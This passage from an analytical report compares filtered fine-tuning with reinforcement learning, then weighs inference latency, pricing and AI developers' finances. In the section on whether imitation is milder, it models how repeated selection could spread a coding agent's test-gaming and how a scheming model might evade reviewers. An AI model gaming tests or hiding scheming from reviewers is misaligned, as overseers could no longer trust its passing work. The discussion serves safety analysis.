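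∇p = average over all sampled answers of r(y) × ∇ log π(y)

Wrong answers contribute nothing, because their reward is 0. Fine-tuning on the correct answers raises their average log-probability, and its gradient is

average over correct answers of ∇ log π(y) = ∇p / p

If 5 of 100 attempts at the 7⁹⁹⁹ question give the answer 143, both methods add up the same five gradient terms. RL divides the sum by 100 and fine-tuning divides it by five, so the fine-tuning gradient points the same way but is 20 times as long. A smaller step size cancels the difference.

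With many questions, the match with plain RL is exact if the developer keeps every correct answer. Costello and colleagues kept one correct answer per question, which divides each question's gradient by the model's success rate, p, on that question. Hard questions then count for more than in plain RL, but training still pushes up the success rate on every question.

Many RL methods also push down wrong answers, but at the first step this doesn't change the average direction of the update. The average of ∇ log π(y) over the model's own answers is zero, so giving wrong answers −1 instead of 0 only doubles the average gradient.

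*STaR* describes its method as an approximation to policy-gradient RL, the family that includes GRPO. The general idea is older, and AIhub's *reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (2020) describes a version that applies well beyond language models.

The two methods share a first step, but RL then samples new answers from the changed model, while fine-tuning keeps using the old ones. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that when rewards are sparse, fine-tuning on selected data maximises a lower bound on the RL objective. The bound gets looser as the model moves away from the one that wrote the answers, and sampling a new set tightens it again. So the more often a developer resamples, the closer filtered fine-tuning comes to RL. *RL-STaR* (2024) objects that the training dynamics of the two "differ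 fundamentally", but its argument is about when each method is guaranteed to converge and does not affect the first step.

Training a model on its own correct answers can work nearly as well as more complex reinforcement learning. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO with RAFT, which samples four answers per question, trains on the correct ones and resamples from the updated model. RAFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on three maths tests from 23.6 to 52.3 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 56.3. Correcting for samples drawn from an older version of the model and limiting the size of each update brought RAFT to 56.1. RAFT learned faster at first, but its answers soon became less varied and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues call RAFT "arguably the most basic RL algorithm".

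Filtered fine-tuning seems to be a form of reinforcement learning, since it also trains a model towards its own high-scoring outputs. Even distilling power sampling into a model fits this description. Tomihari and Sato prove that power sampling's target is the optimal solution to an RL problem in which the reward is the model's own log-probability, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. This reward is the model's confidence, though, while researchers who worry about scheming mostly object to rewarding results.

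### How far selection moves a model

The amount of selection matters as well as its direction. Best-of-n selection draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers measure how far this moves a model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original. For each selected answer, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made it, then average over the selected answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The usual formula is

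KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score below a given one. Ordinary sampling makes every value of u between 0 and 1 equally likely, while taking the best of n multiplies the likelihood of each value by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of that factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best of n draws, log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula.

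For n = 8 the result is 2.08 − 0.88, or about 1.2 nats. For n = 64 it is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. A typical selected answer is then about 3.3 times as likely as it was before for n = 8, and about 24 times as likely for n = 64.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which earlier papers had assumed was exact, is an upper bound. The formula overstates the shift when many answers tie. If a model is right half the time and the score is 0 or 1, the shift never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. On the 7⁹⁹⁹ question, which the model gets right 5 per cent of the time, the best of 8 answers is right 34 per cent of the time, with a shift of 0.4 nats. The best of 64 is right 96 per cent of the time, with a shift of 2.7 nats.

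A single round also limits how much more common any one answer can become. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for the best-of-n distribution in which no answer becomes more than n times as likely. A response that the original model gives once in a million attempts would appear at most once in 125,000 after best-of-8 selection.

Repeated rounds remove that protection. If training reproduces the best-of-8 distribution exactly, taking the best of 8 samples from the new model is equivalent to taking the best of 64 from the original. Sessa and colleagues use this to get the effect of a large n by repeatedly distilling best-of-n with a small n.

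| Rounds of best-of-8 | Samples per question | Equivalent single selection | Upper bound on the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Best of 8 | 1.2 nats |
| 2 | 16 | Best of 64 | 3.2 nats |
| 3 | 24 | Best of 512 | 5.2 nats |
| 10 | 80 | Best of about 1 billion | 19.8 nats |

The second round adds 2 nats to the bound, more than the first, because it favours answers the first round had already made more common. Each later round adds about 2.1 nats (log 8).

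Nobody could afford to draw a billion answers to every query, but a developer could in principle get the same selection pressure from 80 samples per training question over ten rounds of training. So distillation lowers the running cost of a low-RL design and can also improve the model much more than inference alone could.

These figures assume that every round copies its target perfectly, which no real training run does. A right-or-wrong check also limits how far the model can move on any one question. Once every answer ends in 143, the filter rejects nothing, and the model has moved by log 20, or about 3 nats. But developers move on to harder questions, and selection on a graded score, such as speed, code quality or a customer's rating, has no obvious stopping point.

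### Whether imitation is milder

One argument that distillation is safer than open-ended RL is that, between rounds, the developer can look through a fixed set of examples before the model learns from it. Each of Costello's rounds used two thousand solutions, which a small team could read in a few weeks. The developer can remove a solution that passed because a test was faulty, or one whose reasoning looks strange. A typical RL run updates the weights after every batch, so it has no natural pause for someone to read the attempts first.

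Training on only the correct answers is also stable, according to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), because the objective then has an upper limit. The most the model can do with a fixed set of good answers is learn to copy them. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that distilling best-of-n also creates less incentive to exploit flaws in the scoring than standard RLHF does, because only the ranking of answers matters and an extremely high score earns nothing extra. They warn, however, that a large enough n will still lead to over-optimisation.

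Paul Christiano's scheme of amplification and distillation takes inspected imitation furthest. In the amplification step, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of the current model. In the distillation step, a new model learns to imitate the answers they reached together, and copies of the new model are used in the next round. To find the last three digits of 7⁹⁹⁹, one copy might find that 7²⁰ ends in 001, another might look for a number that gives 1001 when multiplied by 7, and the person would combine the two results. Christiano has compared this loop to AlphaGo Zero's, with the person and the copies in place of the tree search.

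An answer enters Christiano's training set because a person followed the steps that led to it, whereas *STaR*'s filter accepts any reasoning that ends in the correct answer. This difference is a substantial safety advantage if people can split up the problems that matter and if small errors don't build up from round to round, but both are open questions. Christiano also allowed for some RL in the distillation step, so a developer could follow the scheme and still reward results.

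Brandes's proposal to chain many model calls is close to amplification, and distilling it would undo part of its safety case. If the developer trains only on the final answers, the model learns to do in one call what previously took many, and the readable text that passed between calls disappears. Training on the whole chain of steps keeps that text but saves less compute, because the model still has to write it.

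If selecting on outcomes is the hazard in RL, filtered fine-tuning shares it. Mallen and Shlegeris's example of a coding agent with some faulty tests applies here too. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's attempts game the tests, and these pass 90 per cent of the time, while honest attempts pass 30 per cent of the time. Each round of filtering then triples the odds that an attempt games the tests. The share of such attempts grows from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent after one round, 45 per cent after four and 71 per cent after five. These numbers are invented, and the calculation holds the pass rates fixed, but the arithmetic would be much the same for RL.

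Brandes's objection to how RL assigns credit also applies to filtered fine-tuning. Every token in the training set is there because of how its answer ended, so training favours early tokens that set up a good result, just as RL does. This happens even though filtered fine-tuning resembles ordinary next-token prediction, the kind of training Brandes prefers.

In the coding example, inspection has to remove two-thirds of the gamed solutions that pass to hold their share at 1 per cent. That is plausible for crude cheating in 2,000 short programs, but much less so for a million day-long software projects. A scheming model's work might contain nothing to catch, in which case neither the filter nor the reviewers would remove the schemer. Selection would then favour it only if it passed more often than an honest model. Inspection helps prevent this, because a schemer that avoids gaming the tests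 for fear of reviewers gives up its advantage.

Whether distillation is milder than RL therefore depends on how a developer does it. One round of training on outputs that people have read is a limited step, but many rounds with an automatic check amount to RL. *Agent Q* (2024) notes that only the number of rounds keeps the model near its starting point in such methods. A developer that gave up RL for safety reasons but allowed itself unlimited filtered fine-tuning would have given up very little.

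Limiting distillation to one round might lose little of the possible improvement on the tasks researchers have tested. Gemma-2-2B made about two-thirds of its total improvement in the first round, and the 9-billion-parameter version made more than nine-tenths. A developer could also avoid rewarding results at all by training on the answers to which the model assigns the highest probability, as Potraghloo and colleagues did. In a small comparison with equal numbers of steps and samples, their method scored about 4 points higher than GRPO on MATH500, though they caution that both runs were far smaller than a normal GRPO run. On long agent tasks, the plateau in *CUA-Master* suggests that stopping early would lose more capability.

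None of these experiments tested whether filtered fine-tuning makes a model more likely to scheme. Researchers could test this by repeating Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' experiment with one round of filtered fine-tuning, then several, and checking whether the gap between the model's observed and unobserved behaviour widens as it did under RL.

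## How extra inference compute affects response time

A customer willing to pay for nine times the inference may still refuse to wait nine times as long. The wait depends on how the system uses the extra compute. Nine independent attempts can run in parallel and finish in about the same time as one, but nine rounds of revision have to run one after another.

### How a chip serves a model

Gschwind's survey of inference engineering, *AI*, describes two stages in answering a query. The chip first processes the whole prompt in a single pass, and the time this takes determines how soon the answer starts to appear. It then produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. The key-value cache stores intermediate results so that the chip does not have to recalculate the earlier text at each step.

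Memory speed usually limits how fast the model writes its answer. For every token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it does very little arithmetic with each weight. If the weights fill 70 gigabytes and the chip can read 3,500 gigabytes a second, each read takes 20 milliseconds, so the model can't write more than 50 tokens a second. If each weight takes up one byte and needs two arithmetic operations, a chip capable of a quadrillion operations a second finishes the arithmetic in 0.14 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

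Providers fill that idle time by batching, or serving many users with each read of the weights. However, the chip also has to read each user's key-value cache at every step. The next table continues the invented example, with a one-gigabyte cache for each user and a chip that rents for $2.70 an hour.

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost of a million tokens |
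|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | $15.21 |
| 8 | 45 | 359 | $2.09 |
| 64 | 26 | 1,672 | $0.45 |

Serving 64 users at once instead of one cuts the cost per token by 97 per cent and nearly halves the speed each user sees. Users may also have to wait for a place in a batch. Gschwind describes systems that start a batch when it is full or when a time limit runs out, and more flexible ones that add a new query when another finishes.

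Developers can also speed up generation without shrinking the batch by splitting a model across several chips that work on the same token together, or by using speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. Gschwind reports that this commonly at least doubles the speed. An RL-trained model and a low-RL system can both use these methods, so they shorten the wait for both without removing the difference between them.

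### Parallel and serial inference

Suppose an RL-trained model writes 100 tokens a second and answers a question in 2,000 tokens, which takes 20 seconds. A low-RL system that needs nine times as many tokens takes three minutes if it has to write them one after another. If it can write nine answers in parallel, it still takes about 20 seconds.

Many methods combine sequential rounds with parallel attempts. With s rounds and p attempts per round, a method uses m = s × p times as much inference as a single attempt. The cost depends on m, but the response time grows only with s. If each round takes 20 seconds, three rounds of three attempts take one minute, while nine rounds of one attempt take three minutes at the same cost.

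Parallel attempts slow one another down a little. In the batching example, eight attempts on an otherwise idle chip each run at 45 tokens a second instead of 49, so they take about 10 per cent longer than a single attempt. The system may also have to wait for the slowest attempt. If one attempt in ten is three times the usual length, a set of 16 has an 81 per cent chance of including at least one that long. A voting system can avoid most of this delay by stopping once enough answers agree. On a full chip, the extra attempts also displace other customers' queries.

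Voting and choosing the best of several answers are parallel methods. Longer reasoning is serial, and so is the original form of power sampling, because each rewrite starts from the result of the last. The version of power sampling with 64 parallel candidates could therefore use more tokens than the original and still answer much sooner. ByteDance's competitive-programming system combined serial and parallel generation. Its 7.6 million tokens per problem would take 21 hours to generate in series at 100 tokens a second, but about 80 minutes if divided evenly among its 16 parallel attempts.

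A system with little RL can respond faster than one with more, because RL encourages long reasoning, which has to be generated one token after another. At 100 tokens a second, a 20,000-token answer, which is about the average length for MiniMax-M1 after RL, takes over three minutes. A base model could make 100 attempts of 700 tokens each in parallel and finish in seven seconds, using about three and a half times as many tokens in total. Parallel attempts help only when a short attempt can find the answer and the system can recognise it.

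### Delays add up for agents

An agent that takes 50 steps and generates 2,000 tokens at each step, at 100 tokens a second, spends about 17 minutes generating tokens. If it generates nine times as many tokens in series at every step, this takes two and a half hours.

A speed of 100 tokens a second is slightly optimistic for a leading model at the standard price. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) gives 68.2 tokens a second for Claude Opus 4.6, and the inference provider Fireworks AI aims for 100 or more only in its higher-priced fast service. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a much faster service, which runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second. This is up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second.

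| Tokens per second | One answer | Nine times the tokens, in series | 50-step agent | 50-step agent, nine times the tokens in series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 37 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 31 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| 100 | 20 seconds | 3 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 750 | 3 seconds | 24 seconds | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |

On the fastest hardware, the agent that uses nine times the tokens finishes in 20 minutes, not much later than the ordinary agent running at 100 tokens a second. The ordinary agent would finish in two minutes on the same fast hardware, but an 18-minute gap will bother fewer customers than a four-hour one.

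Agents also spend time on tasks such as running tests or loading web pages, which faster chips don't speed up. Suppose each of the 50 steps includes a minute of running tests. At 100 tokens a second, the ordinary agent takes 67 minutes and the one that writes nine times as many tokens takes 200, about three times as long. At 750 tokens a second, they take 52 and 70 minutes, so the second agent takes only about a third longer. Faster chips therefore reduce the relative delay as well as the absolute one, at least for agents that use slow tools.

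An agent can also write nine candidate actions in parallel at each step and choose one before acting, which keeps the writing time near 17 minutes. This works if the system can pick the best action from the text, without carrying out all nine.

### What buyers pay for speed

OpenAI and Anthropic charge more for faster answers from the same model. OpenAI's developer price list, *Flagship models*, shows the range of prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026. The prices below are per million output tokens.

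| Service | Price | Multiple of the standard price |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | $20 | 0.5 |
| Background, within 8 hours | $24 | 0.6 |
| Background, within 2 hours | $28 | 0.7 |
| Standard | $40 | 1 |
| Fast | $80 | 2 |
| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $120 | 3 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 | 6 |

OpenAI aims to return the results of batch jobs within 24 hours, according to its *Batch API FAQ*. From March 2027, the same tokens will cost 12 times as much at the highest speed as in a batch job.

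Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same three prices for its own leading model, Claude Fable 5.2: $20 in a batch, $40 at standard speed and $80 in fast mode. Both companies advertise fast mode as up to 2.5 times faster. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the gain is mainly in tokens per second, not in the time before the first token. Fast mode therefore mainly shortens the time spent generating tokens, which is the part of the wait that serial inference lengthens.

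The premium for fast mode has fallen since early 2026. When Anthropic introduced fast mode on Claude Opus 4.6, it charged six times the standard price for the same 2.5-fold speedup, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. On Opus 4.8, Anthropic cut the fast mode price to a third of the price on Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

A price list shows what sellers think speed is worth to some buyers, but not how many buyers agree. It can still be used to estimate how much the wait matters to those who do pay. A customer who chooses fast mode pays an extra 100 per cent of the standard token price to remove at most 60 per cent of the wait, so avoiding the whole wait must be worth at least 1.67 times the standard price to that customer.

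Suppose the tokens for an answer from the RL-trained model cost 3 cents, and waiting for it costs the customer 5 cents in lost time. This customer is barely willing to buy fast mode, which doubles the token bill to 6 cents but reduces the cost of waiting to 2 cents, so the total is 8 cents either way. A low-RL system that uses nine times the tokens in series costs 72 cents, including 45 cents for waiting. If it runs the nine attempts in parallel, the total is 32 cents. For a customer in a hurry, running the attempts in parallel therefore reduces the low-RL system's full cost from nine times the RL-trained model's to four times.

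Paying for faster generation is a much worse way to make up for the delay from serial inference. Using nine times the tokens at twice the price per token multiplies the bill by 18, and the answer still takes 3.6 times as long as the RL-trained model's answer at standard speed.

AI developers have also given up some capability for speed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a smaller version of its coding model, built for real-time work, that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second. Edwards puts that at roughly 15 times the speed of its predecessor. Six months later, OpenAI's Ultrafast mode offered close to that speed without switching to a smaller model. An early customer at the trading firm Jane Street said the mode let developers work with the model in a more focused way.

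Training can also shorten response time by making a model write less, as Meta's RL did with Muse Spark. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra got better results than earlier models on several evaluations with far fewer output tokens, though better pretraining could account for some of the improvement.

There is less evidence about people who leave when an answer is slow. OpenAI gave ChatGPT an "Answer now" button that cuts the model's reasoning short. For free users and those on the $5 plan, it also stopped automatically sending some queries to slower reasoning models and made GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, the default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* connects these changes to users' dislike of waiting several minutes. That connection is plausible for the button, which has little other purpose. Changing the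 default also saved OpenAI money on users who pay little or nothing, so it is weaker evidence of impatience.

### Work that can wait

Much work doesn't need a fast answer. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and rapid changes to code, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks and the automatic checks that run whenever a programmer submits new code. It also keeps fast mode off for companies on its team and enterprise plans until an administrator enables it. In its *Fast mode* guide, OpenAI likewise aims the service at applications people use directly and advises against using it for large batch jobs.

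Sail, a small inference vendor, divides its customers similarly. Its default service is for cases where a person is waiting or where an agent can't start its next step until the current one finishes. It charges about 45 to 65 per cent less for background agents and 60 to 80 per cent less for offline work. Sail can offer these discounts partly because a provider with hours to spare can wait for free chips and run large batches on them.

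The discounts can offset the cost of a moderate amount of extra inference. At half price, a system can use twice as many tokens as an RL-trained model and cost the same as that model does at standard speed. A low-RL developer whose m is below 2 could therefore win customers who pay for standard speed but don't need it. However, it would have no advantage over a rival that sells them the same overnight service using half the tokens.

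According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies or other models that each handle part of the job. Nobody sits watching such a task, so an extra hour hardly matters. But if a two-day project consisted entirely of serial reasoning, using nine times the tokens would stretch it to 18 days. Subagents reduce the delay by working in parallel, though the lead agent still has to wait for their results before it can plan the next stage.

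Some work may run overnight today only because models are slow. OpenAI says its researchers often start a set of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and it expects faster inference to let them go through several rounds in a working day. Someone who can test an idea every half hour gets 16 tries in an eight-hour day, but can finish only one if each try takes nine times as long. As inference gets faster, customers may use the extra speed to iterate more often, and so continue to care about response time.

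### The markets most exposed to delay

A low-RL developer would lose most where a person is waiting, the task is hard enough to need extra inference, and that inference has to be serial. Live coding meets all three conditions, since a programmer usually needs to see one change before asking for the next. So does diagnosing a computer outage, where an agent reads logs, forms a theory and checks it while the service is down. OpenAI also lists voice customer support, investigating suspicious transactions and helping online shoppers as uses for Ultrafast mode. However, many support and shopping questions are easy, and a low-RL model could answer those in one attempt.

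Markets that are sensitive to delay are not always hard for a low-RL system. Anthropic sells a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to customers who want many quick answers on tasks such as sorting messages and extracting data. It charges 50 cents per million output tokens on shorter prompts, an eightieth of the price of Fable 5.2. Sorting and extraction usually need little reasoning, so a low-RL model of similar size might need no extra inference.

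Delay matters little for translating documents overnight, reviewing code in the background or searching for a proof that a computer can check. Proof attempts can also run in parallel, so a low-RL system's main disadvantage there is cost. The effect of delay on long agent projects with a deadline is harder to judge, because it depends on how much of the work is serial reasoning and how much is running tests or waiting for other people.

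## What company accounts and prices show about the incentive

Three AI developers have published detailed finances because they were preparing to sell shares to the public: the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed in January 2026, and Anthropic, which filed its prospectus that October. Real costs from their accounts can replace some of the invented ones in the earlier calculations.

### Inference costs more than a training run but less than research

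Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference for customers. The inference figure comes from press reports that Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 per cent, which implies that serving customers would cost 60 per cent of revenue. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative. The figures for the other two companies come from their listing documents. Amounts are in millions of dollars, except in the last row.

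| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Inference per dollar of research compute | $0.66 | $0.27 | $0.05 |

All three companies spent more on research compute than on inference. But research compute covers much more than training the models a company sells. It also pays for experiments at various sizes, generating artificial training data, and models the company never releases. The spending figures therefore don't necessarily contradict Ord's statement that leading developers spend more on running their models than on training them.

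Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training runs for released models made up 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. MiniMax's share is uncertain because it includes a video model, Hailuo 02, that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is about 12 per cent.

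If Anthropic's share was between 10 and 23 per cent, its final runs in 2025 cost roughly $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion, and inference cost three to seven times as much. Inference also cost about two-thirds as much as all research compute, so both claims are correct for Anthropic. Z.ai had few paying customers in early 2025, and its final runs alone cost more than a year of inference at its spending rate at the time.

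Epoch AI's total for Anthropic is fairly close to the one implied by the prospectus. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, gives compute and infrastructure expense of $4.38 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Revenue in the last quarter was about $2.04 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts that quarter's revenue at 67 to 69 cents for each dollar of compute, which implies an expense of about $3 billion. That brings the year's total to about $7.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion from Epoch AI's two figures. This comparison can't confirm how Epoch AI divided the total.

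### Anthropic's revenue and compute in 2026

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amendment filed on 2 November added third-quarter figures. The next table combines these with Sacra's quarterly figures. The first-quarter expense is the half-year total minus the second-quarter expense.

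| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $0.50 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Sacra, EconoTimes and Fortune all report compute and infrastructure as a single expense, without separating training from serving customers. Sacra notes that this expense includes spending beyond serving customers, so the ratio in the last column is not a gross margin.

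The total still sets an upper limit on serving costs. Even if Anthropic had done no research in the second quarter of 2026, serving customers would have used at most 48 per cent of revenue, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 60 per cent for 2025. Anthropic must therefore have been spending less on inference per dollar of sales, because of higher prices, cheaper computing, more efficient models or some mixture of these.

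Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic is focused on improving its "compute efficiency", the company's term for revenue divided by compute. Investors also have reason to watch this ratio, because Anthropic is offering about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

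A dollar spent on training lowers the ratio as much as a dollar spent on inference, but training lowers it only while the company is paying for it. Suppose half of the $5.6 billion spent in the second quarter went to serving customers. An RL run that cost $500 million would have cut the ratio from about 2.1 to 1.9 in that quarter. If the run then reduced serving costs by 10 per cent, the ratio would rise to about 2.2 in every later quarter with the same sales. A design that needed 20 per cent more inference would hold the ratio at about 1.9 for as long as the company used it. Managers who want the ratio to rise over several quarters would prefer the RL run.

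The ratio is a poor way to compare companies, because they count revenue differently. Anthropic sells many of its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), when a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Anthropic's models, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. Anthropic also pays for the computing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* states that before 2026 OpenAI recorded only 20 per cent of such sales as revenue and did not pay for the computing behind them. Those sales raised OpenAI's revenue without adding to its compute bill.

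Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that more than 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the three cloud marketplaces, and that the company does not disclose how much it pays each provider. The providers' cut is not a compute expense, so the ratio makes these sales look more profitable than they are.

### Putting real spending into the break-even conditions

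None of these accounts lists RL spending separately, because the research bill combines pretraining, RL and experiments on both. The companies also already use RL heavily, so their accounts can't show what it would cost to serve the same customers without it. Any estimate of that cost has to combine the reported spending with assumptions.

For Anthropic in 2025, the simplest estimate uses four:

1. Final training runs took 10 per cent of research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024.
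2. RL accounted for half the cost of those runs, in line with xAI's chart for Grok 4. Chips run less efficiently in RL, so its share could well be higher.
3. Ord's exchange rate, in which ten times more RL is worth about three times more inference, holds for all of Anthropic's queries.
4. The models' lifetime inference bill equals the year's inference bill of $2.7 billion.

RL then cost about $0.2 billion, and inference cost 13.5 times as much. At that ratio, another tenfold increase in RL spending would just pay for itself, according to the calculation in the section on scaling curves. Anthropic would have saved more by spending only 3.6 times as much on RL, which would have minimised the combined cost of RL and inference, reducing it by about a quarter for the same performance.

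On these assumptions, halving RL would save only $0.1 billion and add $1.1 billion to the inference bill. The combined cost would rise by 35 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for a developer at the optimum. Anthropic's gross margin would fall from 40 per cent to about 15 per cent.

The answer changes completely if RL's cost includes the research behind it. The last row of this table is based on a guess that RL, including the experiments needed to make it work, accounts for half of all research compute.

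| What counts as the cost of RL | RL bill | Inference bill divided by RL bill | Combined cost after halving RL | Combined cost after cutting RL to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of final runs, at 10% of research compute | $0.2 billion | 13.5 | Up 35% | 3.0 times as high |
| Half of final runs, at 23% of research compute | $0.46 billion | 5.8 | Up 28% | 2.7 times as high |
| Half of all research compute | $2.05 billion | 1.3 | Up 2% | 1.8 times as high |

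Which row applies depends on what the developer gives up. A company that halves its final RL run but continues its RL research saves only on that run, so it belongs in the top two rows. A company that also ends its RL research saves far more. This makes moderate restraint harder to argue for, because a company that only trains less still pays for most of the experiments.

Rivals might also avoid much of the cost of research. Denain and Wu suggest that a follower can learn from a leading company which methods work and copy its results for a fraction of the original cost. They find only inconclusive evidence of this in the three companies' accounts. If it is true, a follower's one-off cost for RL is closer to the figure in the top row than the one in the bottom row, even when the company that discovered the method paid for all the experiments.

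The fourth assumption is almost certainly wrong for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, since research done in 2025 produced models that customers used in 2026. If serving customers took half of the compute bill in the first half of 2026, inference cost about $4.5 billion in those six months. That is 22 times the $0.2 billion RL bill and 2.2 times the $2.05 billion bill, which counts half of all research towards the cost of RL. At Ord's rate, a little more RL is worthwhile whenever inference costs more than twice as much as RL, so by this measure it would have been worthwhile in both cases.

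In early 2025, Z.ai was spending about $18 million a year on inference, and its final training runs cost about $27 million over a year. If half of that $27 million was RL, Z.ai spent only 1.3 times as much on inference as on RL, and it would have saved money that year by doing less RL and buying more inference. But a chart in Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts Z.ai's annualised revenue at $1.8 billion by October 2026, more than 30 times its rate in early 2025. The extra RL could easily have been worthwhile once its cost was spread over the customers Z.ai was about to gain.

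Some developers also publish their models' weights, so other companies pay for much of the inference. Sacra mentions that US providers such as Fireworks sell access to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot doesn't directly save money when RL makes Kimi K3 cheaper for Fireworks to run. It still has an incentive to train for low running costs if that attracts users, but its accounts would understate the benefit.

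### How much prices would have to rise

A design that needs nine times the inference does not have to cost customers nine times as much, because their payments cover more than inference. Figures from the third quarter of 2026 give a rough idea of the difference.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter. Its adjusted operating profit, which excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable donations, was about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15 per cent. If half of the $9.9 billion compute bill went on serving customers, using about 50 per cent more inference per query would eliminate that adjusted profit, unless Anthropic raised prices or cut other spending.

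The table below again uses Ord's rate and assumes that RL and its experiments made up half of the remaining compute bill. The last column gives the price increase that would restore the adjusted profit if customers kept buying the same amount.

| RL spending | Extra inference | Saving on RL | Adjusted operating profit | Price increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | None | None | $2.5 billion | None |
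| Half | $2.0 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.7 billion | 5% |
| A tenth | $10.7 billion | $2.2 billion | −$5.9 billion | 50% |
| A hundredth | $44.4 billion | $2.4 billion | −$39.4 billion | 247% |

If RL made up only 5 per cent of research compute, as in the simplest estimate for 2025, the price increases would be 11, 62 and 260 per cent. The exchange rate between RL and inference affects the results more than RL's share of compute does. If ten times more RL were worth ten times more inference, halving RL would require a price increase of about 22 per cent, and cutting it to a tenth would require an increase of almost 250 per cent.

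The sampling experiments suggest another case, in which a low-RL design uses nine times the inference for queries that account for a tenth of Anthropic's serving costs, and the usual amount for the rest. The extra inference would cost $3.9 billion a quarter, and prices would have to rise by 23 per cent before counting any saving on RL. That is a large increase, but much smaller than the ninefold multiple might suggest.

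Customers already pay much bigger premiums for better models. Sacra lists output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at $50 per million tokens, five times the price for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But those customers are paying for higher quality, whereas a low-RL developer would charge them more for the same quality that rivals with RL-trained models offered at the old price.

Sacra also reports that many companies use both Anthropic and OpenAI, and move work between them as new models come out. Switching is evidently easy enough for a price difference to matter. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, although higher usage more than made up for it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, suggests that price cuts by competitors may have contributed. If so,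 Anthropic has limited room to charge more than its competitors.

### The supply of chips

These price estimates assume that Anthropic could buy more inference at its average cost, which probably wasn't true in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute, about half of its compute for the quarter.

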